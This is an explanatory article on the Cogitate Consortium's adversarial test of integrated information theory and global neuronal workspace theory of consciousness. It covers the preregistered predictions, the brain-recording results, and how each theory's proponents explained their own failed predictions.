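# How proponents of integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory interpreted the Cogitate results

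## The two theories, their predictions and the results

Integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) are leading scientific theories of consciousness. They give incompatible accounts of how brain activity relates to subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing a face. For years their supporters gathered evidence separately. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, then tested the two against each other in an adversarial collaboration, in which rival theorists help design a study and agree beforehand on the predictions and on what each outcome would mean. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that each theory had failed at least one prediction that its own proponents had endorsed as critical,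 but neither side gave up its theory.

### The theories

IIT starts from experience and works towards the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), the study plan published before the results, lists five properties that IIT's proponents take to be true of every conceivable experience: it exists for its own subject, has structure, is specific, is unified and has definite borders. The proponents then work out, in terms of cause and effect, what a physical system must be like to have the same properties. For a network of neurons, they consider every state an experimenter could force the neurons into and how the network would respond, which gives the network's cause-effect structure.

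IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of the system with the most integrated information, and that each feature of the experience corresponds to a feature of that structure. Phi, the measure of integrated information, is a number that captures how far the structure is irreducible to the structures of the system's separate parts. Two groups of neurons with no connections between them have no integrated information as a pair, however active each group is.

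IIT's core claims do not specify a brain area. Its proponents argue from anatomy that most of the substrate of consciousness is probably in the posterior cortex, the rear part of the brain's outer layer, because its dense, grid-like connections should favour high integrated information. In the protocol, Melloni and colleagues already called this claim about location an "auxiliary prediction" of IIT.

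GNWT explains consciousness by what the brain does with information. In this theory, many specialised circuits process information in parallel and unconsciously, such as the shapes and colours in a scene. If the activity representing an item crosses a threshold, it triggers a brief surge of activity, called ignition, in a network of neurons with long-range connections. The network amplifies this information and broadcasts it to the brain's other systems, and this broadcast makes the person conscious of the item. The network spans several regions, but the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the brain's outer layer, is central to it. On this view, a face can produce plenty of activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain without the person being conscious of the face.

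Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a proposed biological implementation. Integrated information theory places integrated information in the posterior cortex, and global neuronal workspace theory places the global workspace in the prefrontal cortex and associated regions. Ferrante and colleagues tested the implementations because current methods can hardly test the cores. They acknowledge that a theorist can therefore respond to unfavorable results by revising the anatomy and keeping the core.

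### The collaboration and the experiment

Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the project, which began with a meeting in Seattle in March 2018. Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Collège de France, represented GNWT. Giulio Tononi and Melanie Boly of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Christof Koch of the Allen Institute represented IIT. The proponents helped write the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and the interpretation of each possible outcome. The group preregistered all of these by depositing them in a dated public archive.

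Theory-neutral teams were responsible for collecting and analysing the data. The separation was not quite complete, since Ferrante and colleagues, in their list of contributions, name Boly as a methodological adviser and as principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients.

The study measured brain activity in 256 participants using three methods, each with its own participants, according to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, which describes the MEG recordings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, 120 people) tracks blood oxygen and locates activity well, but its timing is imprecise. Magnetoencephalography (MEG, 102 people) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, with precise timing but imprecise location. Intracranial electroencephalography (34 people) records from electrodes surgeons placed inside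 the skulls of epilepsy patients for clinical reasons. Its timing and location are both precise, but only where there are electrodes. The analysts tuned their analyses on a third of the MEG and fMRI data, added the tuned analyses to the preregistration and then ran them on the other two thirds, which left 65 people for the main MEG results and 73 for fMRI.

All participants did the same task, in which they looked at a cross in the middle of a screen while single images of faces, objects, letters or "false fonts" (meaningless letter-like symbols) appeared there. Each category had 20 items, shown in front, left and right views, and each image stayed for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the screen went blank. At the start of each block, participants learned two targets to watch for, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that block, all faces and objects were task-relevant, while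 letters and false fonts were task-irrelevant. In other blocks it was the other way round. The direction an item faced never mattered to the task.

The images were large, clear and alone on the screen. Earlier experiments had mostly compared stimuli that people saw with stimuli that they missed, which mixes consciousness with its consequences, such as deciding and reporting. The consortium instead tested whether the activity that each theory requires is present while someone plainly sees something, even something they have no reason to care about. Strong stimuli also make it harder to attribute a failed prediction to a weak signal. Participants did the task well, with an average hit rate of 96.84% and a false alarm rate of 1.45%, according to the supplement to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The design assumes that people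 stayed conscious of each image for as long as it was on the screen, an assumption Dehaene later questioned.

### The predictions

The proponents and the consortium agreed on three tests, which concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees, how that information lasts, and which areas work together. A prediction was critical if it counted towards the final verdict on its theory.

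| Test | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding of content | Posterior cortex gives the best decoding, and adding PFC does not improve it (non-critical) | PFC activity reveals both category and orientation, whatever the task (critical) |
| Maintenance over time | Content-specific activity in posterior cortex lasts as long as the stimulus (critical) | PFC ignites at the stimulus's onset and again at its offset, and is quiet in between (critical) |
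| Connections between areas | Areas that respond to faces or objects stay in synchrony with V1/V2, the first two visual areas (critical) | Areas that respond to faces or objects briefly synchronise with PFC (critical) |

Decoding means training a classifier to tell from brain activity what a person is looking at. It was non-critical for IIT because the theory concerns information that a system has for itself, through its own causes and effects, rather than information that an outside observer can read from it. That reservation does not apply to GNWT, since content that PFC broadcasts should be present in PFC. Under the agreed rule, a theory failed the test unless its favoured region revealed both the category of the stimulus (for at least one pair of categories) and its orientation (for at least one category).

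GNWT predicts a quiet interval while a picture remains on screen, although people do not feel that the picture vanishes half a second after it appears. According to GNWT, ignition marks an update. Once the workspace has taken in the picture, the brain can store it in a silent form, perhaps through short-lived changes in the strength of connections, until something changes. The picture's disappearance should therefore trigger a second ignition. IIT predicts no such gap, because it holds that an experience is a cause-effect structure, which has to last as long as the experience does.

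### Where content could be decoded

Classifiers could tell faces from objects using activity in either posterior or prefrontal cortex. For the intracranial recordings, Ferrante and colleagues trained the classifiers on task-irrelevant images and tested them on task-relevant ones, with chance at 50%. Accuracy exceeded 95% with posterior electrodes for roughly as long as the image was shown. With prefrontal electrodes it was about 70%, and only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the image appeared. With fMRI, accuracy was about 75% in posterior cortex and about 60% in prefrontal cortex, where the information was confined to the middle and inferior frontal cortex. Prefrontal cortex therefore carries information about what people see even when they don't need it for the task, as GNWT requires.

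The results for orientation were different. With three views to tell apart, chance was 33%. For faces, decoding accuracy in posterior areas reached about 95% in the intracranial recordings and 75% in MEG, both with trials averaged together, and about 45% in fMRI. In PFC, the intracranial recordings and fMRI showed no orientation decoding. MEG gave 35%, barely above chance, and the signal may have leaked from posterior areas. For the intracranial null result, the Bayes factors (BF01), which express how many times better the data fit "no effect" than "an effect", ranged from 5.11 to 8.65. Values above 3 usually count as substantial support for no effect, rather than just a failure to detect an effect.

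Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones did not improve decoding in the intracranial or MEG data, and sometimes made it worse. This fits IIT but does not count against GNWT. Under GNWT, the PFC broadcasts information already present in other areas, so this test could have contradicted only IIT.

### How content lasted

For IIT to pass, activity in posterior cortex had to track the duration of the stimulus and carry information about its content. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 tracked duration. Twelve did so for every category and lay mainly in early visual areas. The other 13 did so for particular categories, mostly faces, and lay in the ventral temporal cortex on the underside of the brain. This was enough for IIT to pass, but only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active as IIT predicted, and most of the rest responded only when the stimulus appeared.

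The consortium also compared patterns of brain activity from moment to moment, to see whether they continued to differ between kinds of image. In posterior cortex, the patterns for faces and objects, and for different objects, remained distinct while the image was on the screen. Information about the orientation of faces was weak and faded after 0.5 seconds. People presumably still saw which way the face was pointing, so this result is awkward for IIT. The theory still passed the test because the agreed criterion required sustained content in at least one feature. In MEG, neither the activity analyses in the gamma band (fast rhythms linked to the firing of neurons) nor the pattern comparison supported either theory.

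GNWT did worse. PFC responded strongly when images appeared, with 99 of its 655 electrodes responding to all categories and 24 to particular ones. But none showed the predicted responses at both onset and offset, and the Bayes factor favoured other models over GNWT's at every prefrontal electrode. The analysis was able to detect the predicted pattern, since it found ten electrodes in visual areas that showed it. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode that responded about 0.15 seconds after both onset and offset, earlier than GNWT predicted. The comparison of activity patterns also distinguished faces from objects in PFC at onset but not at offset. However, the parties had agreed that this comparison was critical only for IIT, because the return of specific content at offset would be hard to detect.

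### Which areas connected

Synchrony was a critical test for both theories. The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency, which reflects whether the rhythms of two brain areas keep a steady relation from trial to trial. If θ is the phase difference between the two areas in one trial, at a given frequency and moment, the measure is the average of cos(θj − θk) over all pairs of trials j and k. It equals 1 if the phase difference is the same in every trial and is close to 0 if it varies at random. The analysts then checked whether, for instance, phase consistency between a face-selective area and its partner area was higher when the person saw faces than when they saw objects.

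The test of synchrony between brain areas supported neither theory. In the intracranial data, face- and object-selective sites did synchronise with V1/V2, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at lower frequencies than IIT's proponents had predicted, and the ordinary response to the appearance of a stimulus explained most of this synchrony. These sites showed no content-specific synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the time window that GNWT had specified. However, the evidence that the predicted synchrony was absent is uneven. The Bayes factors ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for IIT's test and from 2.62 to 5.32 for GNWT's, so some fell below the conventional threshold of 3, and few electrodes were in V1/V2.

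The consortium then tried a second measure, dynamic functional connectivity, which tracks whether the strengths of two signals rise and fall together. According to the supplement, the analysts had found no connectivity through phase and wanted a method less vulnerable to noise. In the intracranial recordings, the new measure showed PFC connecting with both face- and object-selective areas at about the time GNWT predicted. Connections with V1/V2 were brief for object-selective areas and scarce for face-selective ones. These results favour GNWT, but they deserve less weight because they come from an exploratory analysis that the group chose after the planned one failed. With fMRI, the face-selective area showed links to both V1/V2 and the inferior frontal cortex, consistent with both theories, while the object-selective area showed neither link.

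### The verdict and the three voices

Ferrante and colleagues summarized the results by the hypothesis each test addressed. In their summary, IIT passed on its claim that a content-specific set of neurons in posterior cortex stays active for as long as a percept lasts, whatever the task. It failed on its claim that the substrate of consciousness is a maximum of integrated information, which was tested by looking for sustained synchrony. For GNWT, they reported a partial challenge to the prediction that PFC ignites whenever the content of consciousness changes, since ignition came at onset but not at offset. They reported partial support for the prediction that PFC helps broadcast content, since category was decodable there but the result for orientation was inconclusive.

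Calling the decoding result "partly supported" is generous, because the agreed rule required orientation as well as category, and the only sign of orientation in PFC was the faint MEG result, which may reflect signal that leaked from elsewhere. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from outside the collaboration, states more bluntly that neither theory's central prediction survived intact.

The consortium did not declare a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, it treated failed predictions as more informative than confirmed ones. It adopted a "three-voice" discussion because it assumed that people who had agreed on a test might still disagree about its result. In the main article, the consortium gives its own reading and keeps to the predictions and analyses that the adversaries had accepted in advance. The supplement contains the proponents'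 interpretations, in a statement for IIT signed by Boly, Koch and Tononi and one for GNWT signed by Dehaene.

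## How Tononi, Koch and Boly explained the missing synchrony

Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi accept that the results do not support IIT's prediction of sustained synchrony. In their signed statement in the supplement to the article by Ferrante and colleagues, they write that the negative finding is "quite possibly" due to sparse electrode coverage. They also question how the consortium selected electrodes, which frequencies it examined and how it analysed the MEG data. Even so, they argue that the results as a whole support IIT.

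### From experience to synchrony

The prediction starts from the experience of seeing. Someone looking at the *Mona Lisa* sees a face with particular features at a particular place on the canvas, and sees all of this together for as long as they look. IIT has to explain this unity through cause and effect. In the theory, the current state of a group of neurons constrains the states that other neurons in the system were probably in just before and will probably be in next. Two groups stand in a causal relation if these causes and effects overlap. Seeing contours as the contours of a face requires such relations between the neurons that contribute "face" and those that contribute the contours.

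To get from there to something measurable, Boly, Koch and Tononi needed several further steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Every content of experience is part of a cause-effect structure | Core of IIT |
| Features that people experience as bound together correspond to causal relations | Core of IIT |
| Neurons for general concepts such as "face" lie in category-selective areas, and neurons for contours and positions lie in V1/V2 | Assumption about anatomy |
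| Causally related neurons tend to be active in synchrony | Assumption about physiology |
| The synchrony occurs in the gamma band | Assumption about physiology |
| Intracranial electrodes and MEG can detect it | Assumption about measurement |

According to integrated information theory, the causal relations last as long as the percept, so the synchrony should too. But Boly, Koch and Tononi write only that these relations are "likely" to increase synchrony. Missing synchrony doesn't prove that causal relations are missing, because two neurons can influence each other without keeping a steady rhythm. Synchrony doesn't prove a causal relation either, since a shared input can synchronise two neurons that don't influence each other.

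Ferrante and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, calling the result incompatible with IIT's claim that the state of the neural network, including its activity and connectivity, specifies the degree and content of consciousness. That follows only if synchrony is a good measure of the connectivity IIT is about, but IIT's proponents had accepted that it was when they endorsed the prediction as critical. In their statement, they keep the link between causal relations and synchrony and look for another explanation of the result.

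### Too few electrodes, and the wrong ones

Only 12 intracranial electrodes were in V1/V2, compared with 472 in PFC. The analysts could pair electrodes only within the same patient, so the V1/V2 test included just four patients, with 30 face-selective and 21 object-selective electrodes. The PFC test included 81 face-selective electrodes in 19 patients and 57 object-selective electrodes in 14.

This is a real weakness, and it is consistent with the Bayes factors for IIT's test, the lowest of which (1.15) is almost no evidence either way. Ferrante and colleagues concede that limited sampling could explain the null result, but reply that their study offered the best conditions so far for evaluating the prediction. MEG covered V1/V2 in all 65 participants, and every Bayes factor for gamma synchrony in the MEG data exceeded 3 in favour of no effect. The theory leaders had also agreed beforehand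 that the study's combination of methods was the most conclusive available. They could have foreseen that few electrodes would cover V1/V2, because surgeons place electrodes for clinical reasons.

Boly, Koch and Tononi also object to the choice of electrodes. Under the preregistered rule, a category-selective electrode entered IIT's test only if it was active in all three chosen time windows, the last running from 1.3 to 1.5 seconds. The consortium dropped this requirement because so few electrodes were available. According to the proponents, the looser rule let in many sites that probably play no part in consciousness, which could make lasting synchrony look brief. Their objection has merit because few of the face-selective electrodes in posterior cortex stayed active while a face was on the screen, so a pool chosen without regard to duration would probably consist mostly of sites that had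 already stopped responding.

Ferrante and colleagues report that restricting the analysis to active electrodes gave similar results. This weakens the objection only somewhat, because the restriction left even fewer electrodes with which to detect synchrony. It is also hard to treat the shortage of electrodes and their loose selection as separate complaints. Stricter selection would have made the shortage worse, so these recordings could not have satisfied the proponents on both counts. The proponents look instead to a follow-up collaboration that is repeating the experiment in monkeys, with large-scale intracranial and single-neuron recordings.

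### A lower frequency

The consortium analysed gamma activity because it is closely linked to neuronal firing, which IIT treats as part of the physical substrate of consciousness. Boly, Koch and Tononi now suggest that the prediction may have been for the wrong frequencies, and that slower rhythms may be more sensitive to interactions across wide stretches of cortex. As evidence, they cite the 2–25 Hz synchrony that the intracranial electrodes did detect in roughly the first 0.75 seconds, which linked category-selective areas with V1/V2, but not with PFC.

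This effect is poor evidence for lasting interaction. When an image appears, both areas respond at a roughly fixed delay, so their rhythms line up from trial to trial even if neither area influences the other. When the analysts removed this stimulus-evoked response from the intracranial data, no significant synchrony remained. The effect also ended too early, since the images in these trials stayed on the screen for 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Changing the predicted frequency therefore isn't enough to make the prediction fit the data unless the predicted duration changes too. In the MEG data, face-selective areas showed low-frequency synchrony with both V1/V2 and PFC, so if such synchrony supported IIT, it would also support GNWT.

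Boly, Koch and Tononi don't mention a result in the supplement that looks better for IIT. On the exploratory measure, dynamic functional connectivity, face-selective electrodes remained connected with V1/V2 for up to 1 second when faces and objects were relevant to the task, mostly in the gamma band. The connection largely remained after the evoked response was removed. The analysis pooled trials of 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, so 1 second is the whole period for which every image was visible.

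However, face-selective electrodes also remained connected with PFC for up to 1 second, which IIT did not predict. In task-irrelevant trials, which both sides regarded as the cleaner test, face-selective areas showed little connection with V1/V2. This difference is some evidence against the sparse-coverage explanation, because the same few electrodes detected sustained coupling in one condition and hardly any in the other. But the evidence that coupling was absent in task-irrelevant trials is weak (Bayes factor 1.3).

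### The MEG filters

The proponents object separately to the MEG data, where the number of electrodes is not an issue. To extract a single face-selective signal, the analysts built a spatial filter, a weighted sum of the signals from many points in the fusiform region on the underside of the brain. They chose the weights to make responses to faces stand out from responses to the other categories in the first half-second. They built an equivalent filter for objects.

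Boly, Koch and Tononi point out that these filters used the broadband response instead of local gamma activity. The broadband response probably mixes signals from areas that become more active and areas that become less active. IIT's prediction concerned only activated areas, so they conclude that the MEG analysis "did not formally test" it.

A filter based on gamma activity would have been closer to the prediction, but the objection is not evidence that such a filter would have found sustained synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues list the relaxed electrode rule as a departure from the preregistration, but not the MEG filters, so the proponents seem to be criticising the planned method here rather than a departure from it. If their objections to both the MEG and the intracranial analyses hold, the prediction remains untested, and the missing synchrony is not evidence for or against IIT.

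### Eye movements and the fading of orientation

Boly, Koch and Tononi offer a different explanation for why information about the orientation of faces faded from posterior cortex after 0.5 seconds. Even when people try to look at a fixed point, their eyes make tiny jumps called microsaccades. Neurons in V1/V2 each respond to a small patch of the visual field, so when the eyes shift, different neurons respond. The person still sees the face pointing the same way, but the pattern of activity has changed, so an analysis that compares patterns would no longer detect the orientation. The same shift could disrupt synchrony between V1/V2 and higher areas.

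The eye-tracking data give this some support. The proponents note that microsaccades appear to be more numerous after the first half-second, and in the longest trials the average size of eye movements also grew. But the average distance of people's gaze from the centre of the screen rose only from 1.64 to 1.71 degrees of visual angle, for images about 6 degrees wide. Orientation information faded in recordings from 28 patients, but only nine intracranial patients contributed to the main eye-movement analyses. Information about object identity persisted in the intracranial recordings, although identity may depend more on higher areas that tolerate small shifts.

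Researchers can test this explanation with data the consortium has released. If it is right, orientation information should last longer in trials where the eyes stayed still.

### Whether posterior cortex is enough

IIT's proponents open their statement by saying that the results corroborate the theory's view that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness and that neither PFC nor global broadcasting is necessary. They note that neither the intracranial nor the fMRI data showed information about stimulus orientation in PFC. Classifiers trained on fMRI data from PFC to tell letters from false fonts in one task also failed when applied to the other. The proponents add that few electrodes tracked stimulus duration and that activity fell across much of PFC, which suggests to them that local changes can alter what a person experiences without a brain-wide broadcast.

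Their list leaves out the main intracranial result, in which classifiers distinguished faces from objects in PFC across tasks, and instead includes a control analysis in which they failed to do so. Successful decoding also can't count for much in IIT's favour, because the parties had made decoding non-critical for the theory, so a failure would have counted for little against it.

Recordings of brain activity can sometimes show that a process is unnecessary for consciousness, if people are conscious while it is absent. The study found no information about orientation in PFC. If people saw the orientation and the recordings were sensitive enough, this suggests that PFC need not represent every feature of an experience. But PFC responded to the images and carried information about their category, so the study does not show anyone seeing a face without PFC being involved.

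Sufficiency is harder to establish, because posterior cortex was never active in isolation in this experiment. Boly, Koch and Tononi describe selectively inactivating PFC as the kind of test that would settle the matter. IIT predicts that people would still experience faces in that case, without whatever aspects of the experience PFC contributes. The consortium did not inactivate any part of the brain. Dehaene notes in his statement that the methods are purely correlational, and he is waiting for animal experiments that intervene directly.

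Posterior areas can respond to stimuli during deep sleep and anaesthesia, so their activity alone cannot be sufficient for consciousness. IIT's proponents argue that posterior cortex supports consciousness only while its physiology allows high integrated information, a condition that fails in those states. The consortium did not measure integrated information and tested only awake participants, so its results can't show that this condition separates conscious from unconscious activity.

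Boly, Koch and Tononi also allow that parts of PFC could belong to the substrate of consciousness. They argue that much of PFC is a patchwork of segregated columns, which does not favour high integrated information, but that any prefrontal region with a grid-like organisation and dense connections to posterior cortex could qualify. Parts of the inferior frontal gyrus, for instance, might contribute an abstract or evaluative aspect to the experience of a face. This allowance predates the data, since they quote their own remark from 2016 that they "bear no preconceived enmity to the prefrontal cortex".

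They needed the allowance because of an exploratory fMRI analysis. The consortium had excluded areas that responded only to the task, then searched for areas that responded to a category of image whether or not it was relevant to the task. Small parts of the middle and inferior frontal gyri remained, and Ferrante and colleagues write that IIT must account for them. In their tables, they had marked both gyri as regions where an effect would challenge IIT, and the inferior frontal sulcus, the groove between the two, as a place where IIT's proponents thought effects might be found. The general allowance therefore predates the results, but applying it to the inferior frontal gyrus lets IIT accommodate a potential challenge.

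Boly, Koch and Tononi also suggest that this prefrontal activity may only reflect input from posterior cortex or a non-specific response to the appearance of an image. They add that classifiers could not tell an image from a blank screen in any of the activated prefrontal areas. The supplement reports that such decoding succeeded in small prefrontal clusters, including in the inferior frontal gyrus, but these may not overlap with the activated areas.

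### What the proponents said in public

The consortium first presented its final results in New York in June 2023, at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Three neutral judges gave a qualified victory to the side that places consciousness at the back of the brain, according to Science's *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023). Koch also conceded a bet at the meeting.

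In 1998 Koch had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would discover a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness within 25 years, according to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*. On 23 June 2023 the two men agreed that the search was still going on and declared Chalmers the winner, according to an account quoted in Leiter Reports' *Chalmers/Koch bet regarding consciousness* (2023). Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes Koch handing over a bottle of Madeira on stage.

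By conceding the bet, Koch accepted that science had not yet found the neural basis of consciousness. The consortium's mixed results helped settle that question, because two leading theories still disagreed about where to look and neither had passed all its tests. But the bet was not about IIT, which Tononi first published in 2004. Koch could lose it and still believe that IIT was right, because a theory can be true before the evidence for it is clear.

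Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues released the results in summer 2023 as a preprint, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness*. IIT's proponents were still working on their published statement at least until December 2024, since it cites two preprints from that month. They therefore had more than a year to consider their conclusion that the study corroborates IIT. Tononi and colleagues were blunter in a separate reply to researchers who had called IIT pseudoscience, writing that the researchers' open letter "had much fervor and little fact" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025).

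## How Dehaene and colleagues explained the missing response at stimulus offset

Stanislas Dehaene accepts that some of the results challenge GNWT, but he thinks the limitations of the experiment can explain them. In his signed statement in the supplement to the article by Ferrante and colleagues, he argues that participants probably noticed each image, began thinking about something else and never consciously registered its disappearance. If so, GNWT did not require a second ignition. He considers the brief response at onset the more important finding.

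### The response at onset

Dehaene identifies the brief, category-specific burst of PFC activity at onset as ignition, which GNWT predicted and IIT did not. The burst occurred however long the image stayed on the screen and whether or not it mattered to the task. In his February 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene said that the burst counters a 2014 study by Frässle and colleagues. They showed a different image to each eye, which makes perception switch between the two, and found that frontal activity at the switches fell when people no longer had to report them. They concluded that frontal areas serve report and introspection.

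The new result is good evidence against that conclusion, though Ferrante and colleagues can't rule out that people stayed somewhat engaged with categories that had mattered in other blocks. Orientation was always irrelevant, so it was a cleaner test, and the evidence for prefrontal involvement in that test was weak or absent.

Dehaene also counts it as a success that connectivity briefly rose between PFC and the areas that respond to faces and objects. This finding comes from dynamic functional connectivity, the exploratory measure, rather than the preregistered one, but it has some independent support. In MEG, the exploratory measure linked PFC with face-selective areas at the predicted time both in the third of the data used for tuning and in the remaining two thirds, but it showed no such link for object-selective areas.

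Ignition also came earlier than GNWT's proponents originally expected. They had associated it with the P300, a brain wave that typically peaks 0.3 seconds or more after a stimulus, but Dehaene now says it can start at about 0.2 seconds. He expects the delay to depend on the strength of the stimulus and how distracted the person is, so an early response to large, clear images would fit his account. But he gives no formula for the delay, so the timing is a weak test of the theory.

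### The argument about attention

Dehaene's explanation of the missing offset response has five steps:

1. People can fail to see a perfectly visible stimulus if their attention is elsewhere. In inattentional blindness, for example, someone absorbed in a task misses an obvious object.
2. Awareness can also come at a different time from the stimulus. A cue that appears after an image has gone can still bring that image into awareness.
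3. Participants probably became aware of each image briefly, since they remembered the images later, and then thought about other things.
4. The disappearance of an image was never informative or relevant to the task, so they probably did not attend to it.
5. Ignition occurs only when something enters consciousness, so GNWT did not require one at offset.

The first two steps rest on well-known effects, but the third and fourth are conjectures about these participants, who pressed a button when they saw a target and never reported how long they were aware of an image.

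Dehaene writes that it would be surprising if people stayed conscious of every image for its full duration throughout such a long experiment. That is plausible, but it isn't enough to explain the missing response. If participants had noticed, say, a third of the disappearances, the average over many trials should still show a weakened offset response. Dehaene's explanation therefore requires that participants hardly ever noticed the disappearances, and that their attention moved on from even the shortest images within half a second.

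The eye-tracking data weakly suggest that attention did shift. Ferrante and colleagues reported that in the longest trials, pupil size did not differ between task-relevant and task-irrelevant images in the first half-second, but did in the second and third half-seconds. Pupil size varies with mental effort, so people may have been treating the two kinds of image differently by then. However, pupils react slowly, so the difference could reflect something that happened soon after onset. It also doesn't show whether people noticed the disappearance.

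### What Dehaene had agreed to beforehand

Dehaene's attention argument predates the results. Melloni and colleagues, including Dehaene, submitted their protocol in November 2021, when data collection was about half complete. They write that GNWT predicts a brief ignition at offset "if this offset is consciously detected" and if it produces a prediction error, meaning a mismatch between what the brain expected and what it received. Elsewhere they say only that ignition occurs at onset and "possibly also" at offset. They also write that while a picture stays constant, the workspace is free to turn to other conscious thoughts.

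The same protocol contains the assumption, which Dehaene now rejects, that participants would experience each image for as long as it was visible. Under that assumption, they would have detected the offset. A prediction error should also have occurred, at least for the shorter images, because participants couldn't know how long an image would last. The preregistered criterion therefore made no exception for inattention.

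Dehaene said in the 2026 lecture that the offset prediction "did not work", but that it was not a core prediction of GNWT because it depends on where attention is. The protocol partly supports him, since it names decoding content from PFC as the most critical GNWT prediction in this experiment. But the preregistration also made the offset prediction critical, and ranking decoding first makes the failure to decode orientation from PFC more serious.

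Dehaene's explanation also changes how GNWT accounts for the quiet interval between onset and offset. Ferrante and colleagues describe GNWT as saying that the experience continues through that interval, so the workspace has to update when the picture disappears, or the person would go on experiencing it. Dehaene says the experience has probably already ended, because the person is thinking about something else. His explanation removes the need for an update at offset, but it also means that the experiment did not test how GNWT explains an experience that lasts.

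### The consortium's replies

Ferrante and colleagues call the missing offset response the most substantial challenge to GNWT. They give three reasons for taking it seriously:

- Visual areas responded robustly when images disappeared.
- The same images produced strong responses in PFC when they appeared.
- The switch from an image to a blank screen clearly changed what people experienced, so the workspace should have represented it.

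The first two replies show that the methods could detect an offset response and that the images could drive PFC. They are good answers to the claim that the signals were too weak, but Dehaene attributes the missing response to attention. He can accept that visual areas responded because, under GNWT, they can register a change without the person becoming conscious of it.

The consortium also looked for the offset response by selecting the most informative electrodes, which improved the comparison of activity patterns in PFC, and by trying time windows that would catch an earlier ignition. It also ran a decoding analysis aligned to when the image disappeared. None of these analyses revealed the pattern GNWT predicted. The pattern also did not appear when the images were relevant to the task, although PFC then held stronger and longer-lasting information about their category. Dehaene can answer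 that the disappearance was irrelevant in those trials too.

One MEG result looked better for GNWT. Alpha-band activity in the cingulate cortex, which GNWT includes in the workspace, changed at both stimulus onset and offset. Alpha is a slower rhythm that tends to fall when neurons fire more. But the pattern was absent from the tuning data and depended on the analysis settings, and the signal may have leaked from posterior areas. Dehaene does not cite this result in his statement.

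Only the third reply directly addresses Dehaene's argument, and it is a claim about experience, which nobody measured. It is natural to suppose that seeing a face vanish changes one's experience, even if one is thinking about something else. Dehaene would say that the change must reach the workspace to become conscious. But if activity in PFC is the only sign that it did, no result from PFC could count against the prediction. Testing his explanation requires a separate measure of when people are conscious of an image. Lepauvre, Engeser and colleagues have tried to provide one in *How Does the Brain Sustain Visual Experiences?* by measuring how images delay a second task. The paper, whose co-authors include Dehaene, Melloni and the consortium, describes the prefrontal results as a challenge to GNWT if experience follows the stimulus.

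### The surprise memory test

Dehaene's claim that people noticed every image is based on a memory test. Ferrante and colleagues gave the test to 39 people in a control experiment, separate from the brain recordings, to check that participants had seen the task-irrelevant images. These people did two 40-trial blocks of the main task, followed by an unexpected test on 40 old images, half task-relevant and half irrelevant, and 20 new ones. They said whether each image was old or new and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

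The analysts measured memory with d′, a measure of how well people tell old images from new ones, where 0 means they can't. Relevance made no significant difference for objects and letters. When the images had been irrelevant, d′ was 0.35 lower for faces and 0.33 lower for false fonts. Confidence did not differ with relevance for any category. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that it is highly unlikely that people failed to consciously perceive the irrelevant images.

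This is reasonable evidence that people usually noticed the images at some point. The evidence is weaker for faces, which supplied many of the main results, although people may have seen the faces and remembered them less well only because they paid less attention to them. It also does not show that people noticed every image. Each person saw only five old images per category in each condition, so the test could easily miss a small difference.

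The test cannot show how long awareness lasted, because someone could remember a face whether they had been aware of it for a fifth of a second or for the full 1.5 seconds. Participants did not have to remember when an image had disappeared or which way it had been facing. The result is therefore consistent with both the consortium's assumption that people experienced the image throughout and Dehaene's suggestion that they soon moved on.

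### The consequence for posterior cortex

If Dehaene is right that people stopped being conscious of each image after a fraction of a second, IIT's main success is less impressive, because the posterior electrodes that stayed active for as long as the image was shown were tracking the stimulus rather than the experience. Dehaene writes that GNWT predicts the same activity and treats it as unconscious processing, since visual neurons can respond selectively during inattention and even under general anaesthesia.

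The result could even count against IIT if neurons that supposedly formed part of an experience's substrate stayed active after the experience ended. IIT's proponents could reply that the experience continued without attention, because IIT does not require a content to enter a workspace to be conscious. The two sides therefore disagree about both what people experienced and the brain activity behind it.

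In the lecture, Dehaene attributes to IIT the "naïve prediction" that a stimulus generates a conscious experience for as long as it is present. This is unfair to IIT, because Melloni and colleagues write in the protocol that IIT expects its substrate to persist for the duration of the *experience*. The design, which both sides had accepted, added the assumption that the experience lasts as long as the stimulus. If that assumption is false, the experiment did not properly test either theory's prediction about duration.

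### Orientation and identity in PFC

GNWT's other main difficulty is that PFC activity carried little detectable information about the images beyond their category. The comparison of intracranial activity patterns found no information there about the identity of individual faces, objects, letters or false fonts. For face orientation, Ferrante and colleagues report substantial or stronger evidence against decoding in 34–55% of prefrontal voxels (the small volumes into which fMRI divides the brain) and evidence for decoding in only 1–9%. The rest were inconclusive.

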